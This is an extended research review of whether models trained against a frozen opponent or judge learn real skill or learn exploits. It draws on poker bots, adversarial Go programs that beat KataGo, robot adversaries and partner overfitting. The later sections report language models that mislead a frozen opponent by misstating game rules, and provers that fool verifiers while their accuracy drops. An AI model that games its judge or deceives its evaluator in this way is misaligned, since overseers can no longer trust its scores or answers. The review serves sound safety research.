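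Cepheus plays poker almost perfectly, but it doesn't look for weaknesses in its opponents. It profits only from the mistakes they make against sound play. Similarly, a judge that makes few errors on the work of a very capable, honest prover has been tested by a prover that wasn't looking for its weaknesses.

### Attacks that find only part of the weakness

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) approximates the best response to no-limit programs with a method called local best response. The attacker knows the program's strategy, so after each action it can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hand the program might hold. It then picks the most profitable next action, assuming that both players will check or call until the end unless the program folds at once. Because the attacker plays legal poker, its average winnings can't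 exceed those of a true best response, so they are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

The researchers tested four competition programs, including the second- and third-placed entrants of 2016, and found with 97.5% confidence that each had an exploitability above 3,180 mbb. A program that folded every hand would have lost less than a quarter of that. In the competition, the margin in each match among the top three was less than 24 mbb.

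The attack won less from the third-placed program, Act1, than from the second-placed one, Slumbot, although Slumbot had beaten Act1 head to head. This doesn't establish that Act1 was harder to exploit, because the winnings are only a lower bound on how much a program can lose, and that bound depends on the attack. Against Hyperborean 2013, for instance, an attacker with 56 bet sizes won 619 mbb when it could bet from the start, but 5,062 mbb when the researchers made it check or call through the first two rounds, which stopped it from placing large bets too early.

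In another test, Lisý and Bowling built a program that distinguished every possible hand but planned for only a few bet sizes. An attacker limited to the same bet sizes lost 536 mbb, although an exact best response with those bets would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes, the attacker won 2,403. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a poker program is safe or that a judge is hard to fool.

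An exploiter can also be trained by reinforcement learning. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that fixing one player turns a two-player game into an ordinary single-player problem. Freezing the judge does the same for a prover. In a simplified no-limit game, their exploiter won 99% of the maximum possible from an opponent that acted at random, while local best response won 65%. Against an opponent that always called, the learned exploiter won 69% and local best response won 99%, because local best response's assumption about future play happened to be exactly right.

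Timbers and colleagues also argue that exploitability alone is a poor measure of strength. A strong chess program with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest measuring, in addition, how much training an exploiter needs. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies a related test to Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Learned exploiters won about 1.0 units per round against a version of Solly with little training, but about 0.25 against later versions. The later versions were harder to exploit by this method, though another method might have won more against them.

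### Exploiters that lose to other opponents

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling tested strategies built to exploit a particular opponent. For each of seven limit hold'em programs, they recorded millions of hands of its play, modeled its strategy in a smaller version of the game, and computed a best response to the model. They then played each best response against its target, the other six programs, and CFR5, a near-equilibrium program.

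Each exploiter beat the program it was built to beat, by between 33 and 2,170 mbb, but the exploiters lost 42 of their 49 matches against other programs. The largest win was against A60, a failed experimental program from which CFR5 won only 93 mbb. The exploiter built for A60 lost to every other program by at least 305 mbb. A60 beat all six exploiters built for other targets, even though it was by far the weakest program in the group.

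Exploits did carry over between closely related opponents. Two of the targets, S1239 and S1399, came from the same algorithm and the same simplified game, and differed only in how long the algorithm had run. The exploiter built for S1399 won 75 mbb from S1239, compared with 106 for the exploiter built for S1239. Even this small change in the opponent reduced the winnings by about 30%.

### Trading exploitation for safety

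To make exploiters less brittle, the researchers changed the opponent. In their modified game, the opponent must follow the fixed model with probability p, and with probability 1 − p it may play whatever hurts the exploiter most. The exploiter can't tell which is happening. Its equilibrium strategy in this game is a restricted Nash response. If u(σ, τ) is what strategy σ wins on average against strategy τ, the exploiter chooses σ to maximize

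p · u(σ, fixed model) + (1 − p) · min over τ of u(σ, τ)

When the value of the game is zero, the minimum in this formula is the negative of σ's exploitability. Setting p = 1 gives a pure best response, and setting p = 0 gives an equilibrium strategy that does not depend on the model. For any p above zero, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more from the model than the optimal one, because such a strategy would score higher on the objective.

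This helps, for example, against the rock-paper-scissors player who picks rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each. Always playing paper wins 0.1 points per game and has an exploitability of 1. Playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third wins 0.067 points with an exploitability of 0.33, so the exploiter keeps two thirds of the profit at one third of the risk. Randomizing between the equilibrium and always playing paper, at the same risk, would win only half as much as this mixture. The restricted response is the equilibrium for p below about 0.83, the paper-and-rock mixture from there to about 0.95, and pure paper above that.

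The trade-off curves in poker have a similar shape. The pure best responses to two of the programs, PsOpti4 and A80, had exploitabilities of several thousand mbb, and small reductions in p removed much of that risk at little cost in profit. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling then chose p for each target so that the response had an exploitability of about 100 mbb. In the full game, the winnings from each target were:

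| Target | CFR5 (near equilibrium) | Restricted response | Best response to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 |
| S1239 | 70 | 111 | 106 |
| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 |

Playing safely reduced the profit by nearly three quarters against the two weakest targets but barely reduced it against the three S programs. The restricted responses also won 36 of the 49 matches against programs they weren't built for, whereas the pure best responses had won 7.

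The fixed model is also a source of error. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, modeled a slightly over-aggressive poker program from a million observed hands. As they raised p, the trust placed in the model, the exploiter won more and more from the model, but its winnings from the real program eventually fell. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the exploiter both less profitable and easier to exploit. They addressed this by varying p from one decision to the next, according to how much data supported the model there. A judge is also a model, of correctness, and training a prover on the judge's score alone corresponds to setting p = 1 at every decision.

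Exploiters can be more versatile if they learn to recognize their opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained an agent against a mixture of strong players, deliberately flawed ones and its own past versions, and let it see earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc hold'em, a six-card game, it won about 1.0 big blind per hand from the flawed opponents, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained only against strong versions of itself. It did similarly well against flawed opponents it had not trained against, and it stayed close to equilibrium play against strong ones. Researchers have yet to show this in full-sized poker, and a prover that trains against a single frozen judge doesn't face a comparable variety of opponents.

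### Where the comparison with provers breaks down

The exact poker figures are for an exploiter that knows its opponent's whole strategy. Johanson and colleagues doubted that an exploiter without this knowledge could win the full 135 mbb from the least exploitable program of 2010. A prover sees only the judge's scores, so its training may also miss the worst exploits.

Poker also has no gold check, because winning chips from a flawed opponent is the purpose of the game. A prover that gets a wrong answer accepted, by contrast, has failed at the task its developer cares about. Poker is also zero-sum, so a player can beat the value of the game only through the opponent's mistakes, while a prover can also raise its reward by giving more right answers. We therefore can't infer from poker how often training against a frozen judge will produce exploits instead of better answers.

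The restricted Nash response doesn't transfer directly either. Its safety term assumes the most hostile opponent possible, and the most hostile judge would reject everything. Every prover would then get the same safety score, so the term would have no effect on training. A useful version would need a second judge whose objective is to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Damer and Gini propose a method for games that aren't zero-sum. Their player weighs its prediction of the opponent against the possibility that the opponent will respond in its own interest, and sets a separate limit on its worst-case loss.

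## Did the programs that beat superhuman Go systems play good Go?

The programs did not play good Go. They won almost every game against KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public, but lost to amateurs, including a novice. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained the programs by having them play against frozen versions of KataGo. Researchers have computed exact best responses for limit poker, but Go has about 10^172 possible states, which is too many for that method, so they have to train an exploiter instead.

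In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Neighboring stones of the same color form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Players can also pass, and the game ends after two passes in a row. The player who controls more of the board wins.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. For each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next move and estimates KataGo's chance of winning. The search explores sequences of future moves, and each "visit" adds one position to the tree. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that with more than about 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

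### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues call their exploiter an adversary. Its network was much smaller than KataGo's and started from random weights. Training repeated these steps:

1. The adversary plays games against a frozen version of KataGo. It can only place stones or pass, like any other player.
2. Before each move, the adversary searches ahead. Whenever it is KataGo's turn in the search tree, the program draws the reply from KataGo's own network.
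3. The training program updates the adversary's network using only the adversary's turns, since the goal is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough (at first, more than half of its games), it moves on to a stronger version of KataGo.

The second step is the main difference from ordinary Go programs. On its own turns, KataGo's search follows the move with the highest value of

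average result so far + α · P · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and α is a constant. The first part favors moves that have worked well, and the second favors promising moves that the search has barely explored. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the replies that are worst for KataGo.

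The adversary's search uses almost the same rule on its own turns but doesn't assume the opponent replies well. Suppose a move wins unless the opponent finds one particular reply. An ordinary search that finds the reply rejects the move. If KataGo's network would choose that reply only 5% of the time, the adversary's search gives the move a 95% chance of winning.

The fourth step, the curriculum, gives the adversary opponents it can beat early in training. A network with random weights would lose nearly every game to the final KataGo and learn little from the results. The first curriculum started with a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Without search, that version lost every game to a program that placed stones at random and passed when passing would win, so an untrained adversary had an easy way to start winning.

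### Winning by passing

The first adversary, called the pass-adversary, won 99.9% of its games against the final version of KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves scattered stones in the area KataGo dominates. Two human players would normally agree that these stones are lost and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these games have no such step, so the stones prevent KataGo from scoring the territory around them. KataGo passes anyway, and the adversary then passes too and wins with its corner.

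In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost 247 this way. After its last move before the end, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a winning margin of about 135 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by about 86 points.

This was a real mistake, because KataGo had trained on variants of these rules, and the researchers had set it to play by them and switched off its options for human-style scoring. But it was easy to prevent with more search. When KataGo searched with just 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. The rate rose to 88% if the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, but neither method worked once KataGo used 32 visits.

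Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo by hand. The patched program could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory that was certainly its own. It played about as well as before, and the pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

### Capturing the ring

The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, with a longer curriculum that went from an early version of KataGo to the final one with 131,072 visits per move. The resulting cyclic-adversary used a completely different method. Its training took 14% as much computation as KataGo's, although an earlier version of the adversary trained with 7.6% already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

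| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | No search | Pass | 99.9% |
| Patched | No search | Pass | 0% |
| Patched | No search | Cyclic | 100% (1,048 games) |
| Patched | 4,096 | Cyclic | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | Cyclic | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | Cyclic | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | Cyclic | 72% |

The last two rows come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could be between about 58% and 83%. Even so, KataGo lost most of the games at that setting, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

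The cyclic adversary starts badly and soon falls far behind. It builds a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. A player with a few months' experience might find the moves that would save it. But KataGo usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence until just before the capture, often until one move before.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network counts the empty points next to a ring several times, because information travels around the loop and the network doesn't detect that it has returned to where it started. KataGo would then rate the ring as much safer than it is. Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones to break a ring while leaving the rest of the game almost the same, and KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. This gives Wu's explanation some support, but it shows only that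 the ring matters, not that double counting is the reason. Rings are rare in normal play, so few appeared in the games KataGo played against itself during training.

More search reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits, the researchers went back to the last position it could have won. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in the same test on five games lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five, even with a billion visits. The adversary had trained against versions of KataGo that searched more, and its traps against those versions took longer to play out.

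### The non-transitivity test

An adversary could beat KataGo by exploiting a quirk or by playing better Go, so a high win rate alone doesn't prove exploitation. Go has no definitive test of playing strength, so Wang and colleagues looked for a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. If the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats some other player, and that player beats the adversary, then the adversary's wins must depend on something particular to KataGo.

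One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the cyclic-adversary by 36.5 points as black and 65.5 as white, and beat the pass-adversary even more easily. The cyclic-adversary also played over 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

The evidence that KataGo beats professionals is partly indirect. Wang and colleagues started from another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and estimated KataGo's strength from games between programs. This assumes that strength is transitive among ordinary players, though not for the adversary. More direct evidence comes from July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, as the Korean journalist 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin needed help, starting the second game with a two-stone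 handicap worth about 17 points and winning by 4.5, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in the games against humans, the adversary's search still predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network, so it was planning for KataGo rather than a human. They doubt that a better model of the human would have helped much, because the adversaries often failed even against other versions of KataGo. For example, as the pass-adversary trained against the final version, its win rate against the weaker version from the start of its curriculum fell to about 22%, whereas a generally strong player would have kept beating the weaker version.

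### Other programs and human players

The cyclic-adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but a beginner would normally win no games against either program.

People could use the weakness more flexibly than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, ranks one level below the top amateurs, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. After studying the adversary's games, he played without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone, and he beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. The adversary's exact moves therefore suited KataGo, but several programs misjudged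 rings.

Professionals now know about the weakness too. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, quotes the eight-time champion Ke Jie as saying that people can beat top programs by pretending to be stupid. Retraining has made the original attack much less effective, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new ring attacks that beat retrained programs.

### A second attack, on AlphaZero

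Timbers and colleagues used a similar method on replicas of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that also learned Go by playing against itself. Their exploiter, too, searched ahead using the opponent's network to predict its replies. When they trained it directly against two versions of AlphaZero with 800 visits per move, it won about 20% of its games against one and 40% against the other. The version that was harder to exploit was the weaker player, and won 23% of its games against the other.

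The curriculum made a large difference. The exploiter trained first against AlphaZero with one visit per move, then with 10, and so on up to 800. Timbers and colleagues put its win rate at around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the same training curves as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. They also estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits was between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman, so their own attack beat a much stronger opponent. The AlphaZero experiment supports the finding that strong self-taught programs can have serious weaknesses, but win rates against AlphaZero alone can't show whether the exploiter also became good at Go.

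### Would a prover do the same?

A program could beat KataGo by playing better Go, just as a prover can satisfy a judge by giving right answers. Exploiting a weakness in KataGo earned the same reward, and the programs in both of the main training runs learned to do that instead. So having an honest way to earn the reward does not by itself prevent exploitation.

In practice, though, the pass-adversary had little chance of winning by playing good Go. KataGo's training had taken the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on a single V100 graphics processor, compared with about 20 for the adversary. The adversary's network was the same size as those KataGo had used early in its training, and needed about a fiftieth of the final network's computation per position. To beat KataGo at 4,096 visits by ordinary play, this small network would have had to play far better than any human.

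A prover built on a language model usually has some skill before training starts. If it already solves 30% of its problems, training can reinforce right answers from the first step, whereas a Go network with random weights has no good play to reinforce. The Go results are therefore most relevant to problems where the prover almost never finds a right answer but sometimes produces a wrong one that the verifier accepts.

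The design of the experiment also favored exploits. Wang and colleagues chose random weights for the adversary partly to encourage it to look for weaknesses rather than simply become a stronger Go player. They also let it consult KataGo's network while planning each move. A prover in the usual training loop can't test half-finished answers on the judge, and it rarely gets a series of easier judges to practice on. Timbers and colleagues' win rate jumped when they used a curriculum, which suggests that a prover without one could miss existing exploits.

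In one additional run, Wang and colleagues started an adversary from the weights of an early KataGo version, so that it already knew some Go, and trained it against the patched program. It still found an exploit, which relied on seki, a standoff between two groups in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should pass. The patch usually prevented KataGo from passing, and the adversary repeatedly set up standoffs in which KataGo had to make the losing move. The adversary lost to the unpatched program, which could pass. Some initial skill therefore doesn't prevent exploitation. But the early version was still much weaker than its opponent, and the patch itself had created the weakness, so the run doesn't show what would happen to a learner that starts out nearly good enough to win without an exploit.

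Judges may also be easier to exploit than KataGo. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to beat. It had played tens of millions of games against itself, and such training tends to expose weaknesses that are easy to find. Most judges have had no comparable training against an opponent, so a prover may need less help to find their mistakes.

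## What do agents learn from a frozen opponent or partner in other environments?

Agents that train with one frozen opponent or partner often learn behavior that works only with that one. Sometimes the behavior exploits a weakness, as in the attacks on KataGo. Sometimes it is a harmless habit that the partner relies on but other partners don't understand. In both cases the agent's score drops when researchers replace the opponent or partner, so they can't tell from the drop alone whether the agent learned an exploit or a harmless habit.

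In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) gave their adversaries less help than the Go adversaries had. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train simulated robots against frozen opponents, which they call victims. The adversaries could see a victim's movements but not its network, and they received a reward only at the end of each game.

### Winning without standing up

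In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid robot, the victim, tries to run past a second one to a finish line. Like the study's other victims, the runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, and stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

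To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary from the runner by replacing its observed position with a fixed, typical one. This raised the ordinary blocker's win rate to 78%, but against the adversary the runner won 99% of games. The adversary had therefore been winning because the runner could see it, not by blocking the runner. A similar test for a judge would be to hide the prover's explanation and check whether the judge then accepts fewer wrong answers.

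A limp robot and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass, so strange positions alone were not enough to win, and training had found positions that disrupted this particular runner. The evidence is weaker in a penalty shootout, where those two untrained robots won as many as 30% to 50% of games.

The attack didn't always work in sumo wrestling. A robot that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The adversary also did poorly when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe, and the four-legged body has fewer joint positions to observe (15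 numbers instead of 24). But a four-legged robot may also be harder to topple, which could explain the same result.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against a mixture of the two opponents mostly prevented this, although the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from just under half. Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them. These won at least as often as the original had, but they had to make physical contact to do so, by lying down and tripping the runner.

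### Overfitting to a training partner

An agent can also become dependent on a partner without attacking it. When two agents learn together, each adapts to the other's habits, and researchers say that an agent overfits to its co-player if it then does badly with anyone else. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with joint-policy correlation:

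1. Train several pairs of agents separately, with the same game and method but different random seeds.
2. Let every first player play with every second player, and enter each pairing's average total score in a square matrix.
3. Compare the diagonal, which holds the pairs that trained together, with the rest of the matrix.

The average loss from swapping partners is

loss = (matched average − mismatched average) / matched average

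One of their games was laser tag, in which agents move around a map they can only partly see and earn points by hitting each other with a light beam. On a small map, matched pairs scored 30.44 points in total and mismatched pairs scored 20.03, a loss of (30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44, or 34.2%, although all the agents had trained in the same way. On a larger map, where the agents saw less of their surroundings, the scores were 20.15 and 5.71, a loss of 71.7%.

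The loss was only 0.3% in a game where agents collected apples and 2.2% in one where they each had to reach a destination, presumably because neither task required much coordination. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) likewise found that driving agents did about as well with separately trained partners as with their own. Lanctot and colleagues proposed training against a population of partners to address the problem in games where it does occur.

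Both agents kept learning in these experiments, so neither was frozen. The results show a loss of generality, because the training was not designed to make either agent exploit a fixed weakness in the other.

### Strangers in the kitchen

This dependence does more harm in cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but the opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent plans for a perfect partner and expects 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

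One study used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks in a shared kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it for a shared reward. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with a model of human play. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while their partner filled the other one. In another, they acted as if everyone would walk around the counter in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

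Carroll and colleagues trained agents alongside a frozen model that imitated recorded human players. When paired with 60 real people, these agents outscored agents trained with other AI agents in three of five kitchen layouts, and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. So training with a frozen partner can work well if that partner resembles the ones the agent will meet later.

The cause of the other agents' failure is less clear. A cook that always uses the top pot might be following a convention, or it might never have seen a kitchen in which the bottom pot was full. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by recording situations that arose when separately trained agents played together, then using them as starting points for training. Each agent still trained only with itself, so it could become familiar with the situations but could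 not agree on a convention with another agent.

They then built new kitchens in which only one cook can see which dish to make. In some of them, that cook can press a button to show both cooks the recipe, for a small penalty. Agents that train together avoid the penalty by inventing a signal, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. The last row of the table gives results for one of these kitchens, where scores can be negative.

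| Kitchen | Ordinary training: own partner | Ordinary training: stranger | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| New kitchen with hidden recipe | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |

In the three original kitchens, training from varied starting positions helped agents regain much of the score they had lost with partners they hadn't trained with. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations had caused most of the failures, though gaps of 44 and 71 points remained in two kitchens. In the new kitchen, varied starting positions hardly helped, because a new partner can't know what an onion on the counter means.

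### Private conventions and exploits

*ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behavior that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate. A convention is private if outsiders don't know it. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), pairs of agents learned private conventions for sending each other tokens about their own state. A receiver's probability of the correct reading rose from 0.334 to 0.803 with a token from its training partner, but tokens from other pairs helped little because each pair had given the tokens different meanings.

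A verifier is also partly a partner, because when the prover's answer is right, both do best if the verifier accepts it. The prover can therefore gain by learning how to present right answers so that this particular verifier accepts them. Suppose a prover solves 70% of its problems, and the verifier accepts 60% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%. If the prover learns an unusual layout that makes the verifier accept 95% of right answers, with no effect on wrong ones, the rate rises to 69.5%. A second verifier might accept only half of the right answers in that layout and the same 10% of wrong ones, which gives 38%.

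The prover still solves 70% of its problems and the first judge is no easier to fool, so the large drop under the second judge may not come from an exploit. It could also come from a private convention, which raises the verifier's true-positive rate, whereas an exploit makes wrong but accepted answers more common. Swapping judges can't distinguish the two without a gold check.

However, a convention can turn into an exploit. A cook has no reason to signal the wrong recipe, since both cooks would lose points, but a prover with a wrong answer gains from sending the signal for a right one. If the judge accepts wrong answers more often when they have the special layout, training will reinforce the layout on wrong answers too. The button in the new kitchen is safer than an onion on the counter because it always shows the true recipe. Anil and colleagues' bit task had a similar safeguard, since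 the prover could not send the symbol "1" when the bit was 0.

A frozen judge restricts which conventions can form, because the prover can only find signals the judge already responds to. Two agents that learn together can give any token any meaning.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models can form conventions during a conversation, without further training. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had partners take turns describing ambiguous figures for the other to identify. By the end, pairs of GPT-5 models chose the right figure 99% of the time and pairs of people 93%, but mixed pairs of one person and one model were right about 70% of the time. Prompting the model to write short, humanlike descriptions helped a little, but mixed pairs remained less accurate than pairs of people. A judge built on the same model as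 the prover might similarly understand explanations that people find hard to follow.

Other results are less discouraging. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) found that GPT-5 agents can succeed at a similar task without forming agreements specific to one partner. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) mixed two language models in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The mixed teams scored between the two models' own averages, but this is preliminary evidence from one pair of models.

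Training with a frozen partner produces clearer losses. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in conversation with different simulated users, while the same two judges scored the results. One simulator was a language model told to act like a user. Another was the same model after training on messages from real users. The researchers then swapped simulators and compared the scores, out of 100:

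| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing model | Trained with the model tuned on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Model tuned on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another tuned model, not used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing model gained 20 points with that model but only about 12 with the others. Some of those 12 points may reflect what the judges tend to score highly, because the same judges also supplied the training reward. In a study of writing tasks with 283 people, participants preferred this assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the tuned simulator 58.1% of the time.

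An assistant trained with simulated users mainly loses generality, because these users tend to be clear and cooperative and give it little practice with vague or impatient people. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that one GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of customer-service-style tasks with real users, but 82% to 84% when frontier models played the users. They also trained agents with a frozen simulator designed to be more realistic, and these agents did better with all nine unfamiliar simulators than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

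### Language models that exploit a frozen opponent

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found exploitation in a bargaining game. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. Over many rounds, both do best if they tell the truth and let the player with the winning hand take all the coins.

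The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen 120-billion-parameter model, GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to earn more at the large one's expense, sometimes by misstating the rules. For example, when it had scissors and the large model had rock, it would write that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and the large model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano showed a similar pattern.

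By contrast, new learners could not exploit a frozen opponent that Piche and colleagues had trained to cooperate with cooperative players and punish greedy ones. They cooperated with it instead. The opponent's weights were fixed, but its moves still depended on what the other player had done. Most judges, however, give one verdict on each answer and have no later round in which to punish a prover for misleading them.

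*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured how much an opponent could gain from the predictable choices of six current models in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent fitted to each model's past choices gained between 16% and 56% over its equilibrium payoff. When the models could use a randomizer, the opponent gained at most 14%. The opponent was a simple statistical rule, so these results don't show how readily a trained model would find the same weaknesses.

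How well a learned counter-strategy works against other opponents depends on the training opponent. In the strategy game of *TextCraft* (2026), models learn from written handbooks that a teacher updates after each set of games. One model lost its first four games against one bot and then won the next twenty, but it won only 23 of 80 games against eight other opponents. It had learned to counter the units that this bot used, and those counters were often the wrong choice against other opponents.

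Yet training against a fixed opponent can also teach general skill. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with frozen teammates against a fixed, stronger opponent. The model's win rate on the training games rose from 56.7% to 81.1%, and on unseen games it did better than a version trained by self-play.

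## Do language models trained against a frozen judge become more correct or only more convincing?

Language models have become more correct in some experiments and only more convincing in others. In several, accuracy rose and then fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this rise and fall carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimized language models against frozen reward models, which score answers by predicting what people would prefer.

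The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because human ratings of true quality would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of answers. They then froze a small reward model, optimized a language model against it, and used the 6-billion-parameter model as the gold standard for judging the results.

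One way to optimize is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The true quality of the chosen answer followed the formula

quality = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers makes the result worse. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

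Larger reward models led to better true quality, and a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that a similar law, which also accounts for the amount of preference data, fits very well.

### Higher acceptance without higher accuracy

The early rise in quality doesn't always happen. In Wang's math experiments, two small provers, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained against eight frozen judges that had no specific training in judging. The experiments covered 12 pairings of prover and judge, with two to four training runs each.

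Before training, the provers' most likely answers were right on 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. No pairing's average rose by more than 4 percentage points at any evaluation, which is about one standard error. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. The results for the smaller prover were:

| Judge | Judge's AUC before training | Accuracy after 150 steps (33% before) | Acceptance before and after | Fooled fraction |
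|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 2% | 62% → 100% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 11% | 60% → 91% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 21% | 59% → 94% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 30% | 60% → 88% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 |

AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random right answer higher than a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

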